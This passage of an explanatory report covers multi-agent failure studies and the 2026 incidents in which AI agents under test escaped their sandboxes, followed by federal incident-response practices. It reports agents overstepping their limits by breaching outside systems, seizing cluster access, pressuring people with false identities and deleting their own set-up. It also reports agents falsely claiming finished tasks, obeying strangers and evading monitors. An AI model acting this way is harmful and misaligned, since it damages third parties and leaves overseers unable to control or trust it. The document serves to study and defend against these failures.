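The mix of failures also depends on the framework. AppWorld's teams often stopped too early, while OpenManus's teams tended to repeat steps. MetaGPT, which also imitates a software company, had far fewer failures of the first two kinds than ChatDev but more verification failures, so a collection with more MetaGPT traces would have produced different shares. *Maat* (2026), which proposes a set of checks for agent teams, leaves out the frequencies of individual failure types because they changed between versions of the MAST paper.

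Other teams can fail in ways that MAST leaves out. The seven frameworks gave their agents a common orchestrator and workspace, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Its list of failures has no counterpart to three MAST types, including step repetition, the most common one, because they presuppose a shared process. It adds others, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability.

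Not every failure in the table results from teamwork. An agent working alone can also repeat steps, fail to recognise when to stop or act against its own reasoning, and these three types make up 41% of the total. Determining whether the team caused a failure requires a comparison with a single agent, because the labels only describe what went wrong.

### The cost of splitting information

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by dividing the data for a problem equally among several agents. In the simplest problems, such as finding the largest number in a collection, each agent can process its own share and send the result to one other agent. Harder problems depend on data held by neighbouring agents, and the hardest, such as sorting a list, may require every agent to communicate with every other. No agent has a special role, and the agents decide what to send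 and to whom.

The researchers also gave a single agent all the data and defined the relative coordination cost of a team of k agents as

1 − SR(k agents) / SR(1 agent),

where SR is the success rate. Suppose one agent solves 80% of the problems and a team of five solves 48%. The cost is 1 − 0.48/0.80 = 0.40, so splitting the data has lost 40% of the single agent's success. A cost of zero would mean that the team did as well as the single agent.

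With GPT-OSS-120B, teams of two already lost 15% to 49%, depending on the kind of problem. Teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the two harder kinds. Problem difficulty explains little of this loss, because the single agent's success rate differed by only about 15 percentage points between the easiest and hardest problems. Agents in larger teams also contacted a smaller share of the other agents, although the hardest problems required more contact.

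Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather the facts but fail to combine them. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% with partial credit but fully solved only 62%. No team of 50 or more agents solved the hardest problems, though scores with partial credit were still 8–16%.

Partial scores are indirect evidence of what the agents knew. For sorting, the score is the length of the longest correctly ordered sequence in the answer, so a randomly shuffled list of 400 numbers would score about 9%. Comparing different ways of communicating gives better evidence. Agents that shared files exchanged about as much information as agents that broadcast messages to everyone, but consistently succeeded less often. Some of their failures must therefore have happened after the information arrived.

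The test puts teams at a disadvantage in two ways. Every agent must submit the complete answer, though in a real team usually only the orchestrator needs it. The single agent also receives all the data, which is impossible when the data are too long for one model or belong to different people. The three models tested were all downloadable and from 2025, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded in 36.9% of runs overall.

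### Coordination in a survival game

The agents in Silo-Bench only had to agree on an answer. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can also act together over a long period. In its game, ALEM, a team explores, mines, builds and fights. Some jobs require agents to act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one agent starts the job and another has to finish it within a short time. Agents also have specialities, and at the hardest setting a non-specialist succeeds at a specialist's action only 10% of the time.

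The researchers tested 13 language models that had the game's written rules but no practice at it. For comparison, they used reinforcement learning to train agents from scratch for a billion steps, which takes less than two days on one graphics processor. Each score in the table is a percentage of the reward available at the hardest setting.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordinated tasks |
|---|---|---|
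| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Best agents trained for the game | Not compared here | 17.6% |

Gemini coordinated as well as the trained agents without any practice, but it was an exception. The 13 models averaged only 6.2% of the total reward. GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as Gemini at ordinary tasks but earned less than a quarter as much from tasks that required coordination. Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, coordinated better than GPT-5.4. A developer who picks the model that performs best alone may therefore get one that coordinates poorly.

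GPT-5.4's agents traded with each other more than Gemini's did but revived fallen teammates half as often, so frequent cooperative acts don't mean that a team is working well together. Mixed-model teams earned more from ordinary tasks than single-model teams did, but less from coordinated ones.

Three of the researchers also played as a team and earned 22.1% of the total reward at the hardest setting, using 455 of the 10,000 available steps. Gemini's teams averaged 15.4%. The researchers' result shows that a higher score is possible, but it is weak evidence of how an ordinary human team would do, because it comes from one session by people who helped build the game.

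### Two weeks with agents on a live server

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examined what a confused team of agents can do to real accounts and files, which a game score can't show. The six agents had email accounts, lasting memory, a chat service and shell access. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a human owner and its own virtual machine, isolated from personal computers. Inside the machine, the agents could use their tools without restriction and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

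The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners and had no authority over them, and refused mainly those that looked openly suspicious. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine. Another disclosed a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. The agents had been told in writing who their owner was, but no software checked a person's authority before a tool ran.

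Some of the damage came from agents trying to help. One agent had promised a stranger to keep a secret, and it destroyed its own email set-up to remove a message containing the secret. Its owner had to reinstall the software by hand. A researcher told the same agent and another one to respond to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. This was a small amount, but nothing in the set-up would have ended the exchange. Agents also started background programs with no stopping condition and reported the task as finished.

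False reports arose because an agent had done less than it claimed. The agent that destroyed its email set-up said the secret was gone, but it had deleted only the local copy, and its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. The same agent later said it had deleted a researcher's details, but it had removed them only from its memory files, and they remained in the text of the current conversation. An orchestrator that accepted either report would have passed on the error. The scoring program in τ²-bench avoids this problem by checking the database instead of relying on what the agent says.

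The agents also resisted some attempts, refusing to help forge emails or tamper with data. In one case, two agents coordinated their response to suspicious requests. After a researcher pressed an agent into agreeing to leave a chat server, one message from its owner made it stay. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. Many of their cases involve one agent and several people, so they are better evidence about shared settings than about teams with a common task.

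### Remedies with and without measurements

Cemri and colleagues tested repairs on two frameworks. In ChatDev, they first rewrote the agents' roles so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it. They then changed the structure to return work for revision, up to a fixed limit, until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review comment had been addressed. In AG2, they added a verification section to the prompt of a team that solves mathematics problems. Separately, they split the work between a solver, a programmer and a verifier, and let only the verifier end the conversation.

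| Team and test | Original | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, writing whole programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, writing single functions | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The largest gain was on a set of 32 programs, where the restructured team completed 13 instead of eight. With so few programs, the gain could be due to chance, and the team still got most of them wrong. The new AG2 structure made a statistically significant difference with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4, so a fix that works with one model may need retesting with another.

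Tessera and colleagues also found that communication contributed more to coordination in ALEM than memory or reasoning did, and that agents did better when told explicitly how to coordinate. Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when it had only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8% when it also received the coordination rules and cues about particular targets. Both results support giving agents clear instructions and a way to communicate, though nobody has shown that gains of this size carry over to office work or programming.

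Other remedies for these failures are still proposals. *Maat* proposes using fixed code to inspect each handover between agents. The code could reject a message that lacks a required field, which might have caught the phone agent's omission if somebody had listed the username format as one. The match between these checks and the MAST types is conceptual, and the paper acknowledges that public tests of its check on role boundaries are limited. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) points out that researchers identified communication and coordination overhead as central problems for teams of software agents long before language models. But agents now receive their roles in ordinary language, which leaves more room for misunderstanding than a formal protocol does.

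Shapira and colleagues did not test any fixes. Software that verified the requester's identity before releasing an email would have addressed the disclosures, and a cap on automatic replies would have ended the nine-day conversation. Other products already use enforced controls like these, but nobody has repeated the two-week study with them in place.

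## Rules written after agents left their test environments in 2026

Before releasing an agent, laboratories test how well it can attack computer systems, using environments meant to keep it away from real ones. In 2026, agents under test at several laboratories got past those limits and reached outside systems, including, in July, those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. The laboratories changed their procedures, and in October three American agencies published practices for preventing and handling such events.

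### Dates, scale and harm

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July and gained access to its internal systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writes that an OpenAI team had noticed a sign of trouble in late May and done nothing. The team stepped in on 4–5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed a server, but rebuilt the server without fixing a known flaw. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

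Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its own incidents on human error involving an evaluation partner. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, the test machines were connected to the internet after a misunderstanding with that partner, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. As a result, he writes, fifteen outside systems installed a malicious software package. He counts about 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party.

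On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported incidents in its own tests. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and projects in 10 of 122 runs (8%). One agent used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no harm from these actions. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the 8% rate does not apply to products on sale.

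Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises a sponsored article, gives a much lower figure. An unnamed laboratory found six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. Many of those evaluations may have given the agent no way to leave the test environment, so this rate doesn't predict what a customer's agent would do either.

### An incident without an attacker

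In March 2026, Anthropic and Microsoft each told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes American technical standards, that its definitions of a security incident did not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The definitions assumed that somebody had broken in, but an agent already has a valid account. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records both complaints.

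On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that break a limit set by the operator. The limit may define the scope of the task or preserve human oversight, and it may be implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

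(The agencies write "super intelligence" because an executive order told them to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. It doesn't mean that the agents surpass humans.)

A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target (a computer system or its data) and a control incident by its source (the agent), so an event can be either or both.

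| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent under test breaks into another company | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that may only compare prices places a large order | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Text planted on a web page makes an agent leak a file | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes |
| An operator tells an agent to delete a database and regrets it | No, because the operator directed it | No |

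The definition covers agents in ordinary use as well as in tests, so the deletion of PocketOS's database would probably qualify. It includes all of Anthropic's four causes of harmful action except prompt injection.

That exclusion is hard to apply during an incident. Investigators can soon find out which credentials an agent used and what it did with them, but they may not learn until much later whether a stranger's text had redirected it. An employee of BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, makes this objection in the article that Lebanon24 summarises. The exclusion is also hard to apply when one test agent follows instructions left by another, because those instructions came from neither the operator nor an outside attacker.

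### Whom the practices address

The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests.

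The Mitiga co-founder objects that the document does little for the victims. None of the outside organisations on his list was training or evaluating an agent when the incident affected it.

### Before a test

NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". People and other agents should therefore test the controls by attacking them before anyone relies on them. The agencies add that operators should use agents for these tests only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

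Several of the recommended limits are already used in the products described earlier: least privilege, a strict list of permitted network destinations, and a monitored gateway for all permitted traffic. Others relate more directly to the events of 2026. Operators should use each machine for only one test where possible, and confine communication between agents to intended channels. They should also look for any way an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model unmonitored. An agent that did either might continue after the operator had shut down the original.

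Operators should also agree on severity scores, rehearse their response, give outsiders a way to report problems and bring in independent auditors. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that they should assess the risks before a run and begin only when senior leadership is satisfied. One assessment can cover several runs.

The agencies also ask for instructions that clearly state the task's scope and restrictions. An episode at Trajectory Labs in October 2026 shows why. Agents received an impossible task and an order never to stop, and this wording led them to exceed the task's limits. If an agent may not give up, it has only forbidden approaches left once every permitted one fails. The agents' actions could still count as uninstructed, because nobody told them to break a rule.

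Carlini similarly told his compiler agents to keep going until the work was perfect, but they ran in containers without internet access. A better instruction would name the actions the agent must not try and let it report that it can't complete the task. Like any instruction, it would only make overstepping less likely.

### During a test

Operators should monitor the model, the harness, the machine and the network. This includes the agent's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions, since each action may look harmless by itself. For example, an agent that reads a settings file and immediately contacts an approved server may be sending out a password, even though both actions are routine.

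National Law Review also describes canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task requires an agent to touch, so any contact with one shows that the agent has gone outside its permitted limits. Operators should treat the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it.

Agents must not be able to reach the monitors or their logs. For example, if a sandbox fails in one run out of 100 and a separate monitor independently misses one escape in 10, an escape goes unnoticed in one run out of 1,000. If an escaped agent can switch the monitor off, that rate goes back to one in 100.

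When a monitor detects an escape, software should automatically stop the affected run and pause similar agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, disconnecting one machine may not be enough because an agent may be working through several connected services. The operator therefore also has to revoke the credentials the agent used.

Investigators need the model's weights, the test environment and the logs, including the tool calls that a control rejected. People should verify the main facts, and any model that helps with the analysis should come from a different family from the model under investigation.

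### After a test

Before restarting, operators should rebuild from verified copies, repair the flaws the agent used and confirm that every monitor, network limit and shutdown mechanism works. OpenAI's rebuilt server would not have met the requirement to repair known flaws. Operators should also check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them. A successful replay is limited evidence because the same model may act differently on another run.

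If the incident happened during training, keeping a successful escape in the training data could encourage another. OpenAI's researchers attributed the attack on Hugging Face to training that had rewarded such behaviour, according to Lebanon24. However, penalising only the escapes that a monitor catches may teach the model to avoid the monitor. The agencies ask for recovery procedures that avoid both outcomes, and leave the method to the developer.

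Operators should then tell everyone whose systems were affected, including those the agent only passed through. They should meet any legal duty to report and voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. Several laboratories were slow to detect or disclose incidents in 2026. In July an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents had breached a government health portal, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May, according to TechRadar. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI also knew for months that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki before it said so publicly.

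The Mitiga co-founder would add records from the systems the agent acts on, such as login services and cloud accounts. The agent cannot write to these records as easily as to its own logs, and the victims already have them.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI paused some of its training in August. On 26 August it reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that it had moved staff to security work, according to SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*. It paused training of its latest internal model in September, after another agent got past a network limit. Anthropic temporarily halted its outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

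AISI had described further changes by 1 October: more layers of network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test designs. It acknowledged that no one should assume that any single layer is sufficient. Laboratories also began to monitor sequences of actions, as the American agencies later recommended.

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For a training run, it might have to list everything the agents could reach, explain why each limit should hold against a model as capable as the developer expects, and give the results of attempts to defeat those limits. This is more demanding than a checklist, because a reviewer can reject the argument even if every listed item is in place. The developer has to predict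 the ability of a model that doesn't exist yet, and the argument may no longer hold if the model turns out stronger than expected.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, which in effect made staying within scope a condition of release. A model can refuse every harmful request and still fail such a test by being overeager and doing more than it was authorised to do.

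What "reliably" should mean depends on how much people use the model. One that oversteps in one task out of 10,000 would do so about 100 times a day if customers gave it a million tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 independent test tasks without a single overstep, since

(1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.05.

The tasks would also have to resemble what customers ask for. Claude Code's auto mode had widely different results on ordinary work and on deliberately ambiguous requests, so a clean record on easy tasks would be weak evidence.

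### Whether isolation can be enough

The strongest evidence against relying on isolation is a test by the security company Trail of Bits. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes its conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped often enough to convince the tester. Each of a virtual machine's many features is a possible way out. Anthropic had found in May that its hypervisors held up well, but it had mainly observed agents doing ordinary work.

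Green, quoted in Willison (2026), raises a problem that stronger sandboxes would not solve. He points out that agents in separate sandboxes had left one another instructions through a shared service, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal assistants also share channels, such as email and documents. A message that redirects one assistant and makes it pass the message on would spread like a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. OpenAI has released evidence that models will pass on such messages, though Green writes that nobody has yet seen this happen outside a test.

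An SC Media column describes a related weakness in popular coding tools. The columnist's team presented seven cases in which a restricted agent got round its sandbox through trusted software outside it. He concludes that the boundary has to include every system that acts on the agent's output.

The best reply is that the sandboxes that failed were poor ones. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome at Hugging Face. He recommends a published scale that scores seven layers of protection separately, from the separation of the agent from its host machine to the record of what it did. Each layer gets a strength score:

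| Score | How the limit works |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces it |
| 1 | The agent's program can ignore it |
| 2 | Software enforces it, but an operator could change the settings |
| 3 | The operating system's kernel enforces it and nobody can lift it during the run |
| 4 | It follows from the structure of the system |

OpenAI's first network limit for Codex on Windows, which programs could ignore, would score 1 on the scale. Buyers could use the scale to compare products advertised as sandboxed. Coder has a commercial interest in this argument, but OpenAI's unfixed flaw and slow response support it. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, also wants stronger sandboxes, and his group has published software and hardware designs that would make escapes harder.

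Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Trail of Bits showed that a standard virtual machine is too weak, but not how well a hardened one would work. A better sandbox would probably have prevented some of the incidents, but a high score for each sandbox is little evidence about the messages that legitimately pass between them.

How much developers can rely on isolation also depends on the agent's job. A laboratory can run many tests on machines with no outside connection and erase the machines afterwards, so it can rely mostly on isolation for those tests. An email assistant needs a connection to be useful. For connected agents, CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, would limit both which resources the agent can reach and what it may do with each one. An agent that may use a booking service, for example, should be able to change only its own user's reservations.

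### Tested and promised measures

| Measure | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standard virtual machine | Trail of Bits tested it against a cyber-capable model, which escaped |
| Pauses in training | OpenAI and Anthropic carried them out |
| Scope test before release | OpenAI used one and shelved a model |
| More isolation and live monitoring | AISI described the changes, without a measured result so far |
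| Automated shutdown | OpenAI told lawmakers it was developing this |
| Safety cases before training | OpenAI proposed them |
| Common severity scores | NIST, the NSA and CISA list them as future work |

A pause stops the runs it covers, but later runs may be no safer. OpenAI's September incident came after its August pause. The most informative test would be to repeat the AISI tests under the new controls, with the same models and tasks, and count how many of the ten runs still reached real people or projects.

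Mickens told the Harvard Gazette that the laboratories' accounts were plausible but that the public could not fully verify them. He understood why OpenAI might not publish the details of its sandbox, but thought that more people examining it would find more of its problems. Independent auditors could examine the details in confidence. The federal practices recommend this but do not require it.

Two days before the practices appeared, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Cantwell and Rounds had asked the administration to make federal standards and independent testing mandatory. A Senate bill would also require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Even without a new law, the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the voluntary practices to become a benchmark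 for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms.

NIST is still working on the rules. In November it published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), about a May meeting with more than 400 participants. It plans to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly with one part on attacks and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Eurasia Review argues for a short common record of near-misses that laboratories and governments in different countries could compare. It also warns that requirements only the largest laboratories can afford would make it harder for smaller research teams to find and report dangerous failures.
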